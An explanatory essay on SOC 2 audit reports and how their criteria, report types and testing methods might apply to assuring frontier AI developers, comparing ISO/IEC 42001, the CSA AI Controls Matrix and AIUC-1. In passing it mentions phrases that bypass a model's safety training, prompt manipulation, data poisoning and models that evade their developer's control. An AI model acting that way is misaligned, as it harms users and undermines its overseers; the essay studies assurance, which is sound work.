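# SOC 2 reports as a precedent for the assurance of AI developers

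## What a SOC 2 report is

A SOC 2 report contains a licensed accounting firm's opinion on how a company protects data that its customers entrust to it. The opinion covers the company's controls, which are policies and procedures for limiting particular risks. For example, a company may require a second engineer to approve every change to live software, or require the IT department to close an employee's accounts on the day she leaves. Cloud providers, payroll processors and AI companies commission these reports and show them to customers as evidence of security. SOC stands for System and Organization Controls. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), a professional body, introduced the reports in 2011 and sets the standards for them.

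### The four parties

Suppose a health insurer buys access to an AI model and sends claim letters, which contain names and diagnoses, to the AI company's servers to be summarized. The insurer can judge the summaries for itself, but it can't see who at the AI company is able to open the letters, how long copies are kept, or whether a former contractor still has a working password. *Explaining the 3 faces of SOC* (Bourke, 2016) points out that a company that outsources is still responsible for protecting the information, even when the breach happens at the supplier.

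The AICPA calls the AI company the service organization and the insurer a user entity. The service auditor is the accounting firm that examines the AI company's controls and signs the opinion. The AICPA writes the standards for the auditor's work and the criteria for judging the controls, but it takes no part in the examination.

The insurer relies on the report, but the AI company hires the auditor. The company also chooses which services and dates the report covers and which subjects to include beyond security. Chris Halterman of Ernst & Young, who chaired the AICPA task force in charge of the criteria, listed these choices among management's duties in the Journal of Accountancy's *Expanding Service Organization Controls Reporting* (2011).

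The supplier engages one accountant, and all its customers read the same report. Judith Sherinsky, a technical manager at the AICPA, explained in the Journal of Accountancy's *Replacing SAS 70* (2010) that if every customer sent its own auditor, a supplier with many customers would face repeated audits of the same controls. Many suppliers instead answer questions on a web page, which is cheaper. But as Halterman noted, when a supplier writes its own list of controls, nothing defines what an adequate description contains, and each supplier assesses itself against its own criteria.

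### Attestation, and what it is not

Accountants call this kind of work attestation. In the usual kind of examination, according to MNCPA, the Minnesota society of accountants, the responsible party measures the subject matter against a set of criteria and puts the result in a written assertion. An independent accountant then gives an opinion on whether the subject matter meets the criteria or whether the assertion is fair. In the example, the AI company asserts that from January to June its controls over the model service were well designed and worked, judged by the AICPA's security criteria. The auditor collects evidence and states whether she agrees.

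The criteria make a claim such as "our security is strong" checkable, and requiring the company to make the claim itself means someone there is accountable for it. The AICPA's standards also allow a direct examination, in which the accountant measures the subject against the criteria herself, but the AICPA's *SOC 2 Reporting on an Examination of Controls at a Service Organization* describes a SOC 2 engagement as assertion-based. The auditor therefore tests the company's account of its own controls and does not try to discover everything that could go wrong there.

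The type of engagement determines how thoroughly the accountant investigates. A SOC 2 engagement is an examination, in which the accountant seeks reasonable assurance. This is a high but not absolute level of confidence that the subject matter, measured against the criteria, is free from material misstatement. A misstatement is material if it is, roughly, big enough to change a reader's decision. An auditor of financial statements must reach the same level of assurance, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards* of May 2026.

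A review gathers the same kind of evidence as an examination, but much less of it, and yields only limited assurance. The accountant mostly asks questions and compares figures. For example, a reviewer of a company's reported energy use might ask how the staff compiled the number and compare it with last year's, while an examiner would check it against the meter readings.

Agreed-upon procedures are different again. GAO's *Standards for Attestation Engagements and Reviews of Financial Statements*, the US government audit office's rules, state that such an engagement provides no opinion or conclusion. The parties agree on specific steps, such as selecting fifty former employees from the payroll and counting how many still have access. The accountant reports the count, and readers decide for themselves what it means.

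Suppliers often give customers certificates and penetration test results alongside a SOC 2 report, but neither is an attestation in this sense. In a certification, a certifying body checks an organization against a fixed standard, such as one from the International Organization for Standardization, and issues a certificate if it passes. In a penetration test, hired specialists try to break into the system and list the weaknesses they find. A SOC 2 auditor may read the list as evidence that the company runs such tests, but she doesn't attack the system herself. A company can easily do well on one of these exercises and poorly on the other. A penetration tester may find a weakness that none of the company's controls addressed, and a test that finds nothing is no evidence that the IT department will close the next contractor's account on time.

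SOC 2 also stands out for restricting who can sign the report. In *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, an April 2026 Journal of Accountancy podcast, AICPA vice president Amy Pawlicki explained that state law reserves these engagements for licensed certified public accountants (CPAs). A software firm can collect and organize the AI company's records for the auditor, but it can't give the opinion.

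### Inside the report

A Type II report is the fuller version and covers a period of time. The AICPA's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* lists its components: the description of the system, management's written assertion, and the service auditor's report, which contains the opinion and an account of the tests. Firms usually print the opinion first.

**The auditor's opinion** is a letter of a few pages. In a Type II report, the auditor states whether the description presents the system as the company actually designed and implemented it, whether the controls were suitably designed, and whether they operated effectively throughout the period. In a Type I report, the auditor addresses only the first two questions, as of a single date. Halterman explains that suitably designed controls would meet the criteria if they operated. Well-designed controls fail to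 operate effectively more often than one might expect. For example, a company may have a sound rule that two engineers must approve every change, but its engineers may regularly ignore it.

**Management's assertion** establishes who is responsible for what. It is short, and readers tend to skip it because it covers the same three points as the opinion in nearly the same words. In it, management confirms, to the best of its knowledge and belief, that the description is fair and the controls were sound, and that it has a basis for saying so. Management also gives the auditor separate written statements, including one that the information it provided was complete. If the AI company forgot to mention a storage system full of claim letters, management is primarily responsible for the misstatement, even though the auditor also missed it.

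Under the AICPA's formula, management asserts that the controls provided reasonable assurance that the company achieved its "service commitments and system requirements", based on the trust services criteria (the AICPA's benchmarks for security and four related subjects). It does not assert that the data were safe. The auditor then obtains reasonable assurance that management's claim is true. A reader may therefore be highly confident, though not certain, that the controls made it highly likely, though not certain, that the company kept its commitments. A breach could still have occurred during the period. The commitments are also largely the company's own promises to its customers. If the AI company promised nothing about how long it keeps the insurer's letters, and no law sets a limit, keeping them for years may break no commitment.

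**The system description** is the long narrative part, and the company writes it. Halterman counted people, procedures, data, buildings, machines and software as parts of the "system". The AICPA publishes separate benchmarks for the description, the *2018 SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2025). The insurer should first check whether the description covers the service it is buying. An AI company might describe the interface through which business customers send text to the model but leave out its consumer chat application or the machines on which it trains new models. In a June 2026 checklist, the accounting firm Plante Moran put a specific system boundary at the top of its signs of a good report. The list also includes controls written in a testable form and a statement of what customers must do themselves.

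**The tests and their results** appear in a Type II report, usually as a long table. One row might list the control (the IT department closes accounts within one business day), the auditor's test (she compared departure dates with the access log for 25 of the 140 people who left), and the result. If two of the 25 accounts stayed open for nine days, she records an exception, which is a tested instance in which the control did not operate as described. In Plante Moran's view, a "perfect" report doesn't really exist and would be no better than a transparent one. Only this table lets the insurer form its own judgment from the findings, since the rest of the report contains the company's account of itself and the auditor's conclusions.

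### The possible opinions, and "SOC 2 certified"

The auditor can reach four kinds of opinion. An unqualified opinion, which the current standards call unmodified, means that the description and the controls met the criteria in all material respects. A qualified opinion means that they met the criteria except in one stated, material respect. For example, the AI company might have let its reviews of access rights lapse for four months. An adverse opinion means that the failures were both material and pervasive, so the reader should not rely on the controls. In a disclaimer, the auditor gives no opinion because she couldn't get enough evidence and any undetected problems could be both material and pervasive. This could happen if the company had lost most of its access logs.

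Exceptions in the table do not automatically lead to a qualified opinion. The auditor has to judge whether the two late account closures matter, given how many she tested and whether another control would have caught the problem. Unqualified reports with several exceptions are common.

A company can therefore truthfully say it "has a SOC 2 report" even when the opinion in it is adverse. "SOC 2 certified" is a poor phrase for that reason, and also because there is no certificate and no pass mark common to all companies. Pawlicki objected that a uniform badge would imply that all the holders had done the same thing, when an engagement can cover anything from one to all five of the AICPA's subjects, for simple businesses or very complicated ones. "Compliance" is also out of place. The Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, from February 2026, says that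 SOC 2 examinations never use the term, though vendors promise compliance in weeks or hours.

Bourke reported in 2016 that the AICPA had approved a logo that service organizations could display on their websites if they had received a SOC report within the past year. The logo does not show which services the auditor examined or what the auditor concluded.

### From SAS 70 to the SOC family

The confusion predates SOC 2. The earlier standard, Statement on Auditing Standards No. 70 (SAS 70), dates from 1992 and had a narrow purpose. Sherinsky illustrated it with health insurers that outsource claims processing. The processor calculates what the insurers owe, and those amounts go into the insurers' financial statements, so the insurers' auditors need evidence that the amounts are right. Under SAS 70, an auditor examined the processor's controls and reported to the insurers' auditors. Sherinsky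 called the report primarily "an auditor-to-auditor communication". It did not cover whether the processor kept patients' diagnoses private.

Demand for SAS 70 audits rose sharply after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the American law that followed the Enron-era accounting scandals and made companies answer for their controls over financial reporting. As David McCann reported in the magazine CFO in 2010, most firms put a SAS 70 audit on their checklist for suppliers whose work fed into their accounts, and suppliers began to advertise it. NetSuite, which sold financial software over the internet, stated on its website that its SAS 70 "certification" meant customer data was "always backed up and safely stored" and that its service was reliable "now and in the future". Dan Schroeder, an auditor who specialized in these engagements, replied that auditors don't use words like "always" and that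 they expressly make no promises about the future in their opinion letters. NetSuite changed the text when the magazine asked about it.

Customers believed what the advertising implied. The accounting firm PwC wrote in *Getting the right fit on service organization/provider controls reporting* that organizations had commonly believed a SAS 70 report would settle their concerns about privacy and availability, when it covered only the processing of financial transactions. In July 2010 the research firm Gartner (2010) said that SAS 70 was not proof of security, continuity or privacy compliance. Its analysts granted that a Type II evaluation gave a very high degree of assurance about the controls the auditor had examined. But the supplier had picked those controls and paid for their examination, and SAS 70 did not list the security controls a supplier should have.

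Some accountants resented the criticism. Accounting Today's *Gartner Report on SAS 70 Audits Creates Confusion* blamed misuse and ignorance, not the audits. That is partly fair, but some of the misuse came from accountants themselves. Sherinsky acknowledged that many had used SAS 70 to report on matters such as customer privacy, to which the standard did not apply. The AICPA had offered a suitable alternative since 2003, an attestation on security, privacy and availability called Trust Services, but buyers were asking for the report whose name they knew, and relatively few American suppliers had taken up the alternative.

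In 2011 the AICPA replaced SAS 70 reports with three types of report, originally called Service Organization Control reports.

| | SOC 1 | SOC 2 | SOC 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Controls that bear on customers' financial reporting | Controls over security and, if chosen, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy | Same subjects as SOC 2 |
| Measured against | Control objectives stated in the company's description | Trust services criteria | Trust services criteria |
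| Auditor's tests and results | In Type II reports | In Type II reports | Left out |
| Readers | Customers and their auditors | Parties with enough knowledge of the system | Anyone |

The numbers in SOC 1, SOC 2 and SOC 3 identify different kinds of report, not grades. SOC 1 serves the original purpose of SAS 70, and the insurer in the example would want one if the AI model calculated reserves that went into the insurer's accounts. SOC 3 is a public summary with a shorter description of the system, and Halterman warned that it often lacks the detail a customer needs. The AICPA later added SOC for Cybersecurity, which is open to any type of organization and by default covers its whole cybersecurity program, while a SOC 2 examination generally covers the system behind a particular service.

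SOC 2 fixed two defects of SAS 70 as a security report. It gave auditors published security criteria to measure against and required management to sign its own assertion, which auditors had not been required to obtain before. The supplier still controls the system boundary and chooses the auditor, as the security practitioner Lenny Zeltser observes in *Understand the Reality of the SOC 2 Checkbox*. Exaggerated advertising claims also continued. Schroeder had predicted in 2010 that they would carry over to the new names unless business people learned what the names meant, and in 2026 Pawlicki was still explaining that a SOC 2 report is not a certification.

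The SAS 70 episode shows that readers can draw false conclusions from a report that contains no errors. Even if the claims processor's auditor tested every control properly and described the results carefully, an insurer could still form a false belief about patient privacy by relying on the report for something the auditor never examined. Better testing would not have prevented this. An insurer that buys access to an AI model could make the same mistake by treating a sound SOC 2 report on the AI company's handling of claim letters as evidence that the model is accurate or safe, when the auditor examined neither.

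The temptation is stronger with AI companies because some of them do much more than host a service. Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A developer may handle its customers' data impeccably and still build a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. For risks of this kind, developers publish safety frameworks, which are policies on how they test their models for severe risks and what safeguards they apply when a model reaches stated thresholds.

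## The criteria a SOC 2 report measures against

The AICPA's trust services criteria, the benchmarks for a SOC 2 report, are 61 short statements that took their present form in 2017. They are very general. One, for example, requires a company to respond to security incidents by following a defined program, but the company writes the program itself.

### Five categories and 61 criteria

The AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) has a category for each subject in its title. Security means protecting information and systems against unauthorized access, disclosure and damage. Availability means that customers can reach the service, and processing integrity means that the system handles data completely and correctly. Confidentiality covers any information that the company has to restrict, including trade secrets,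 while privacy covers only personal information. The names and diagnoses in the insurer's claim letters would probably fall under both.

Thirty-three of the criteria apply to every category. The AICPA calls these the common criteria and numbers them CC1 to CC9.

| Series | Subject | Number of criteria |
|---|---|---|
| CC1 | Control environment, such as integrity and board oversight | 5 |
| CC2 | Communication and information | 3 |
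| CC3 | Risk assessment | 4 |
| CC4 | Monitoring of controls | 2 |
| CC5 | Selection and design of control activities | 3 |
| CC6 | Logical and physical access | 8 |
| CC7 | System operations, including incident response | 5 |
| CC8 | Change management | 1 |
| CC9 | Risk mitigation, including suppliers | 2 |
| A | Additional criteria for availability | 3 |
| PI | Additional criteria for processing integrity | 5 |
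| C | Additional criteria for confidentiality | 2 |
| P | Additional criteria for privacy | 18 |

The 17 criteria in CC1 to CC5 follow the principles of COSO, a committee whose framework American public companies commonly use to assess their controls over financial reporting. This is why much of a security report is about whether the board oversees management and whether employees know their duties. The other 16 criteria cover most of what an engineer would call security. Open Security Architecture's *SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* lists, for example, wiping data from equipment before disposal (CC6.5), watching systems for anomalies (CC7.2) and managing the risk from vendors (CC9.2).

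According to the accounting firm Baker Tilly, security is the only category that every SOC 2 report must cover. The AICPA's own text allows an auditor to report on any single category. This makes little practical difference, because she must apply the common criteria whichever category she reports on, and those are the full set of criteria for security. A report on security alone therefore uses 33 criteria, and one that adds availability uses 36.

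Within a category, the company can't choose which criteria to include. The AICPA regards the set as complete only if the engagement addresses every criterion that applies. It gives the example of a privacy criterion on how a company collects personal information, which doesn't apply to a company that never collects any directly from the people concerned. The AI company that gets patients' names from the insurer might leave this criterion out.

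### Points of focus

The AICPA lists several points of focus under each criterion to describe what a company would typically do to meet it. Criterion CC2.1, for instance, requires a company to obtain or generate relevant, good-quality information and use it to support its controls. This is hard to apply, so in 2022 the AICPA added more concrete points of focus, such as diagramming how data flows through the system and keeping an inventory of equipment and software.

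The AICPA says that using the criteria does not require assessing whether the company addresses each of these points. The company may adapt a point or substitute its own considerations. Baker Tilly describes the test as whether the controls materially meet the criterion. The list also isn't exhaustive, as EY warned in *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022), so a company could cover every point and still not meet the criterion.

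The points do have some influence. The 2022 revision changed the points but not the criteria, yet EY told companies they might need to change their controls because of it. One revised point deals with getting laptops back from people who no longer need them, and an auditor who has read it will presumably ask whether the company does this. But a customer can't infer from a clean opinion that it does.

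### Why two companies can meet one criterion so differently

Many of the criteria contain the phrase "to meet the entity's objectives". In a SOC 2 engagement, these objectives are the service commitments and system requirements that management refers to in its assertion. The company usually makes the commitments in contracts, service level agreements or public statements such as a privacy notice. The system requirements are what the system must do for the company to keep those commitments.

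The effect is clearest in the availability category, for which the AICPA says it sets no minimum level of performance. Suppose one AI company promises 99.9 percent uptime, which allows just under nine hours of outage a year, and a competitor promises 95 percent, which allows about 18 days. Both can receive an unqualified opinion on availability.

Companies also choose their own controls. Criterion CC6.1, as reproduced in Dispel's *SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, requires a company to put access security around its information assets "to protect them from security events to meet the entity's objectives". Suppose one AI company lets 200 engineers open the storage system that holds the claim letters. Each logs in with a password and a code sent by text message, and a manager reviews the access list once a year. At another company, six engineers have access, each needs a physical security key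 and a colleague's approval, and the permission expires after an hour. An intruder who talks an engineer into reading out a code gets into the first system but not the second. Yet both companies may well meet CC6.1, and their opinion letters would read the same.

SOC 2 sets a minimum standard. The auditor has to conclude that the controls, if they worked, would give reasonable assurance that the company would meet its commitments, given the risks. A single administrator password shared by the whole staff would fail that test. But how strict the minimum is depends on the auditor's judgment and on what the company promised.

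This flexibility is reasonable because a ten-person payroll processor and a global cloud provider face different threats, and a fixed list of required technologies would be out of date within a few years. But it also means that customers can't compare two suppliers by their auditors' opinions alone and have to read the controls described in each report.

### What makes criteria suitable

Under the AICPA's attestation standards, an accountant may take on an engagement only if the criteria are suitable and available to the report's readers. This rule applies to the SOC 2 criteria, even though they may look too loose to measure anything against. Suitable criteria have four attributes.

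*Relevance* means that the criteria bear on the subject matter. The share of employees who have completed an ethics course is a poor criterion for assessing who can copy an AI model, even if the company counts it precisely.

*Objectivity* means freedom from bias. A developer could propose to judge its model by test questions that it picked because the model had already answered them well. Even if the scoring were honest, the criterion would be biased in the developer's favor.

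*Measurability* means that the criteria permit reasonably consistent measurement, in numbers or in words. For example, two competent auditors should agree about whether a second engineer approved each of last year's releases, but they would probably disagree about whether "the model is safe".

*Completeness* means that the criteria leave out nothing that could reasonably be expected to affect the decisions of the report's intended readers. If the criteria for protecting claim letters covered outside hackers but not the company's own staff, they would be incomplete, because an insurer that knew of the gap might choose another company.

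An auditor who uses the trust services criteria doesn't have to argue that they are suitable. The AICPA's standards treat criteria as suitable by definition if a body that the AICPA has designated issues them, and the committee responsible for the trust services criteria had put them out for public comment. The word "suitable" was already in the title of an early version, the AICPA and Canadian Institute of Chartered Accountants' *Suitable Trust Services Criteria and Illustrations* (2003). Before using any other benchmark, such as a customer's questionnaire or a developer's own safety framework, the auditor would have to satisfy herself that it is suitable.

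The rule settles who decides whether the trust services criteria are suitable, but that doesn't by itself show that they are good. They seem measurable in the limited sense that two auditors who examined the same company, with the same commitments, ought to reach similar conclusions. The criteria don't provide a common scale for ranking companies, and the attestation standards don't require one.

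### Applying the criteria to an AI developer

None of the 61 criteria was written with AI in mind, but at first sight several apply fairly easily to a frontier developer.

**Access to model weights.** Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. CC6.1 applies to them as to any other valuable file. CC6.3 adds that people should have only the access their roles require, and CC6.7 covers moving and removing information. An auditor could compare the list of accounts that can read the weights with the account holders' job descriptions, then check whether an attempt to copy the files in bulk sets off an alarm.

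The criteria don't specify which attackers the controls must stop, and controls that would stop a curious contractor may do little against a foreign intelligence service. The weights are also the developer's own property, so the insurer's contract may promise careful handling of its letters without mentioning the weights. The company's commitments to customers would then give the auditor only an indirect reason to examine the weights.

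**Risk assessment.** Under CC3, a company identifies the risks to its objectives and decides how to deal with them. It also considers changes that could significantly affect its controls, which would surely include a new model that can operate software inside the company's own network. Its risks also include the chance that someone tricks the model into revealing the insurer's letters. But the company could leave out the far graver risk that a stranger uses the model to help make a biological weapon and still meet CC3, because such misuse would break no promise to the insurer.

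**Change management for a release.** A single criterion, CC8.1, covers how a company authorizes, tests, approves and implements changes to its system. *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes how an auditor might test this for models. She checks that approvals for moving a model into live use are documented and depend on the approver's role, and that the company signs the weight files and validates them before deployment, which would reveal whether anyone had swapped or altered them. Before drawing a sample, she gets a complete inventory of the models the company built or modified during the period. She compares it with the logs of training jobs to find any omitted models, which could not otherwise appear in her sample.

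CC8.1 sets no pass mark for tests. If the company's policy lets a vice president approve a release despite poor results, and she does so in writing, the control has operated as described.

**Incident response.** CC7.3 to CC7.5 cover how a company evaluates security events, responds to incidents and recovers from them. An intruder in the letter storage is plainly an incident. It is less clear whether it counts as one when users discover a phrase that bypasses the model's safety training. If the phrase exposes one customer's data to another, it clearly does. If the phrase only produces dangerous advice, the answer depends on whether the developer has promised anyone that the model won't give it.

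### Does accurate processing mean a true answer?

Processing integrity seems to be the category that should cover an AI model's output. The AICPA defines it as processing that is "complete, valid, accurate, timely, and authorized to meet the entity's objectives". Its five extra criteria address the specifications for the processing, the inputs, the processing itself, the outputs and data storage.

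This works well for a payroll service. If an employee earns $4,000 a month and the employer must withhold 20 percent, she should receive $3,200. The auditor can recalculate the figure, and nobody disputes what counts as an error.

Now suppose the insurer sends a letter about surgery on a patient's right knee, and the AI model returns a summary that lists the left knee. The request came from the insurer's account, the whole letter arrived, the servers ran the model without a fault, and the insurer received the summary in two seconds. On a narrow reading, the processing had full integrity even though the summary was false, because the system produced the output that the model's weights determine for that input.

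Processing integrity can also be read more broadly. The AICPA says it addresses whether systems "achieve the aim or purpose for which they exist" and perform their functions free from error. A summarizing service presumably exists to produce correct summaries, so on this reading the wrong knee would be a processing error.

The text supports both readings, and which one applies in a given engagement depends on what the company promised. If it had committed to naming the correct body part in at least 98 of every 100 letters, measured on an agreed sample, the auditor could test whether staff run each new version of the model on the sample and hold back any version that scores lower. Her opinion would support some confidence in the error rate but not in any particular summary, since the promise allows two errors in every hundred. If the company has instead warned customers that answers may contain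 mistakes, as AI providers commonly do, it has made few promises that an inaccurate answer could break. Customers are probably safer assuming the narrow reading.

Safety fits the definition even less well. If a user asks how to grow a dangerous bacterium and the model gives correct and complete instructions, the processing is accurate on either reading. The answer is an error only if the specification says the model should refuse. A developer could write such a specification, and an auditor could examine the controls over it, but no trust services criterion requires the developer to write one.

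### The AICPA's proposals of autumn 2026

As of August 2026 the AICPA had issued no criteria specific to AI, but SOC 2 examinations could still cover AI. KPMG's webcast announcement *The future of SOC reporting* lists several ways AI can matter to an examination, including its use in delivering a service and in operating controls. For example, if an AI model rather than an employee screens the access logs for intruders, the auditor has to consider whether the model catches them.

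On October 28, 2026, the AICPA published an exposure draft of new trust services criteria for public comment. According to *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026), the draft merges overlapping criteria, drops some and adds requirements in areas that need more attention. It also contains new points of focus on AI governance, model monitoring, training data, automated decisions, disclosure that an output came from an AI, prompt manipulation (feeding a model text that makes it disregard its instructions) and data poisoning (corrupting the material a model learns from). The AICPA is accepting comments until January 15, 2027. If it approves the draft, the criteria will apply to engagements that start on or after December 31, 2027, though companies may adopt them earlier. In November the AICPA also proposed updates to the criteria for system descriptions (CPA Practice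 Advisor, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*, 2026).

The AI subjects appear as points of focus, so unless the AICPA also changes the status of such points, a company could meet the 2027 criteria without addressing data poisoning if it and its auditor judged the point irrelevant. A company that trains its own models would have trouble defending that judgment, so the draft could change what auditors ask frontier developers. But the subjects Umesh lists mostly concern whether a business can rely on its AI systems. They do not include models that help with weapons or evade their developer's control.

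### Other standards for AI controls

Until then, companies that want to show customers something about AI have several options, which differ in what they measure and who signs the result.

The most conservative is to enlarge the SOC 2 report. Baker Tilly uses the name SOC 2+ for a report that covers an outside framework in addition to the AICPA's categories. Its example of a framework is NIST 800-53, a US government catalog of security controls, but a company could add a set of AI controls if the auditor found them suitable. A licensed accountant would still sign. Journal of Accountancy expects evaluations of AI systems by CPAs to resemble SOC engagements in some respects, whatever people end up calling them. (The word "assurance" is legally regulated in many places.)

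ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for an organization's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews that govern how it develops or uses AI. Accredited bodies certify organizations against it. Because the standard covers the management system, an auditor can confirm that someone at the company is responsible for assessing the impact of a new model without testing the model itself.

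The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix addresses the model more directly. Under its guidelines for companies that train models, the auditor selects a sample of models and confirms that each went through adversarial testing before release, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. The auditor also checks whether the findings led to better controls over inputs and outputs. The matrix is a catalog of controls and does not by itself determine who signs a report, so an auditor could use it as the added framework in a SOC 2+ engagement. However, it still has the problem of self-chosen objectives. Under its control for output validation, a company blocks unwanted behavior "according to organisational policies and applicable laws and regulations", and the company writes the policies.

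AIUC-1 is the newest of these standards and the only one that requires an outside party to test how a product behaves. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, launched it in 2025 for AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as issuing a refund or changing a customer's record. According to Schellman (2026), the first accounting firm authorized to audit against AIUC-1, the auditor collects and writes up the evidence, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. AIUC tests with thousands of adversarial scenarios and repeats the testing every quarter. Sensiba (2026), another auditor, says its work includes reviewing the agent's production code, configuration and logs.

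The certificate's value is disputed. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, an analysis on Zeltser's website, notes that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to submit and with which tools. AIUC also writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to the companies that pass. The analysis compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when issuers paid the agencies that rated their securities. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on claims if they certified bad agents. This gives AIUC a real incentive that a SOC 2 auditor lacks, but the incentive is strongest for harms that the policies cover and weak for harms to outsiders who never make a claim.

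The AICPA has nevertheless supported AIUC. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the two organizations announced a joint assurance certification in October 2026, which they say is the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. The move is surprising because the AICPA's vice president had objected in April to treating SOC 2 reports as a uniform badge.

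| | What it measures | Who signs | Tests of the AI's behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2+ | Controls over a system, against the trust services criteria and an added framework | A licensed accounting firm | Only if the added framework calls for them |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organization's management of AI | An accredited certification body | None required of the auditor |
| AI Controls Matrix | Controls over the building and running of AI systems | Depends on the engagement in which an auditor uses it | The auditor checks that the company did them |
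| AIUC-1 | A particular agent and the controls around it | AIUC, with evidence from an auditor it has accredited | AIUC does them every quarter |

If the insurer wants an agent to approve claims, AIUC-1 may be the most informative choice, because its tests can reveal whether someone could talk the agent into paying a fraudulent claim. None of the four specifies a limit on how much help a new model may give someone who wants to build a biological weapon. Where such limits exist in writing, they are mostly in the developers' own safety frameworks.

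## What Type I and Type II reports test

The AI company in the example requires a second engineer to approve every change to its live software. An auditor can ask whether this control is suitably designed, whether it was in place on a particular date, and whether it operated throughout a period. The answers can differ, but people often don't distinguish between the three questions when they say that a company "has" a control.

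If an engineer can approve her own change by logging in from a second account, the control is poorly designed, even if everyone follows the procedure. If the procedure is sound but nobody has switched on the setting that enforces it, the control isn't in place. If the setting was on in January but an engineer turned it off for a week in March to meet a deadline, the control was in place on January 31 but didn't operate for the whole period.

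| Question | Type I report | Type II report |
|---|---|---|
| Is the control suitably designed? | Opinion as of one date | Opinion for the whole period |
| Was it in place? | Opinion as of one date | Opinion for the whole period |
| Did it operate effectively? | No opinion | Opinion for the whole period |

The auditor answers the second question in her opinion on the system description, not on a separate line of the opinion letter. AUASB's *ASAE 3402 Assurance Reports on Controls at a Service Organisation*, an Australian standard for reports on controls over financial reporting (the field of SOC 1), requires her to do more than ask the staff to answer this question. She must also observe the system in use and inspect records. In a Type I report, the standard also requires her to say that she did no work on whether the controls operated effectively.

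A Type I report is weaker than a Type II, but sometimes it is the only option. A new company with six weeks of records has too little for an auditor to test over a period. Wolf & Company's *Type 1 vs. Type 2 SOC Reports* adds the example of a company whose controls changed materially after a merger. The firm recommends that customers given a Type I report ask why the company chose it and whether a Type II will follow.

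### Four ways to test a control

The PCAOB's *AS 2201* (2007), a standard from the American regulator of public companies' auditors, ranks four testing procedures by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. The standard applies to audits of controls over financial reporting, but SOC 2 auditors use the same four. From weakest to strongest, they are:

- *Inquiry.* The auditor asks the head of engineering whether a second engineer approves every change.
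- *Observation.* She watches an engineer submit a change and a colleague review it. This shows that they can follow the procedure while an auditor is in the room.
- *Inspection.* She reads the tickets, logs and settings that the process left behind, including those from days when nobody was watching.
- *Re-performance.* She carries out the control herself. If the company compares each week's deployed changes with its approved tickets, she repeats the comparison for one week and sees whether she gets the same result.

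Inquiry alone is not enough to conclude that a control works, according to the PCAOB. For example, ANS (2025), a British cloud hosting company, published a Type II report for the year to July 2025. One of its controls required employees to acknowledge the staff handbook every year. The auditor asked the Head of Compliance about this requirement, then inspected the handbook, which contained it, and noted no exceptions in either test. But the auditor also inspected the signed forms for a sample of 25 current employees and found that none had acknowledged the handbook.

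The ranking is only a rough guide, since inspection can be superficial too. *Understanding SOC Automation*, by the American accounting firm AAFCPAs, raises the question of whether a screenshot of a settings page is enough or whether the auditor also needs log files and change records. KPMG's *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) warns of the "test of one", in which an auditor inspects a single instance of a control that is supposed to operate all year. A single alert from a security monitoring system, for example, proves that the system produces alerts, but not that anyone dealt with them consistently.

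KPMG's other example applies directly to the approval rule. Software teams often enforce such a rule through branch protection, a setting in the code repository that blocks unapproved changes. An auditor working from a checklist confirms that the setting is on, which is Type I evidence even when the report is Type II. Because people can switch the setting off and on again, a better auditor looks for monitoring that would reveal whether it stayed on for the whole period.

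### One control from population to result

Suppose the population is the 1,840 changes that the AI company made to its live software between January and June. As with the inventory of models, the auditor first checks that her list is complete. She does this by comparing the tickets with the company's deployment log. This matters because changes that engineers made without opening a ticket are the most likely to lack approval.

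She then draws a sample. According to Wolf & Company's *SOC Report Testing Expectations for a Type 1 & Type 2 Report*, a Type II auditor tests operating effectiveness by sampling randomly across the period. The Australian standard has the auditor consider how often the control operates and how many deviations she expects, and give every item in the population a chance of selection, but it doesn't set a sample size. In this example, she picks 25 changes.

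For each change, the auditor opens the ticket and checks that someone other than the author approved it before deployment and had the authority to do so. If a ticket is missing and she can't find equivalent evidence, the Australian standard requires her to count the item as a deviation. This rule is sensible because a company could otherwise improve its results by losing the records that reflect badly on it.

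The auditor reports the result in the table of tests. ANS had a very similar control, and its auditor reported inspecting the change tickets "for a sample of infrastructure, operating system, database and application changes". The result was "No exceptions noted." The auditor didn't give the sample size. The Australian standard would allow this too, since it requires the auditor to say whether she tested all the items or a selection, but to give the sample size only if she found deviations. A customer may therefore be unable to tell whether the auditor looked at five tickets or fifty. Plante Moran counts a description of the population and any sampling among the signs of a good report, and a customer who doesn't find one can ask the company for it.

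### When exceptions lead to a qualified opinion

An auditor who finds an unapproved change has to investigate how it happened. Under the Australian standard, she may conclude that the deviations are within the rate she expected and the control still works, that she needs to test more, or that the control did not operate effectively. She may dismiss a deviation as an anomaly only in "extremely rare" circumstances, after extra work to establish that it isn't representative of the population. She has to report the number and nature of the deviations whatever she concludes.

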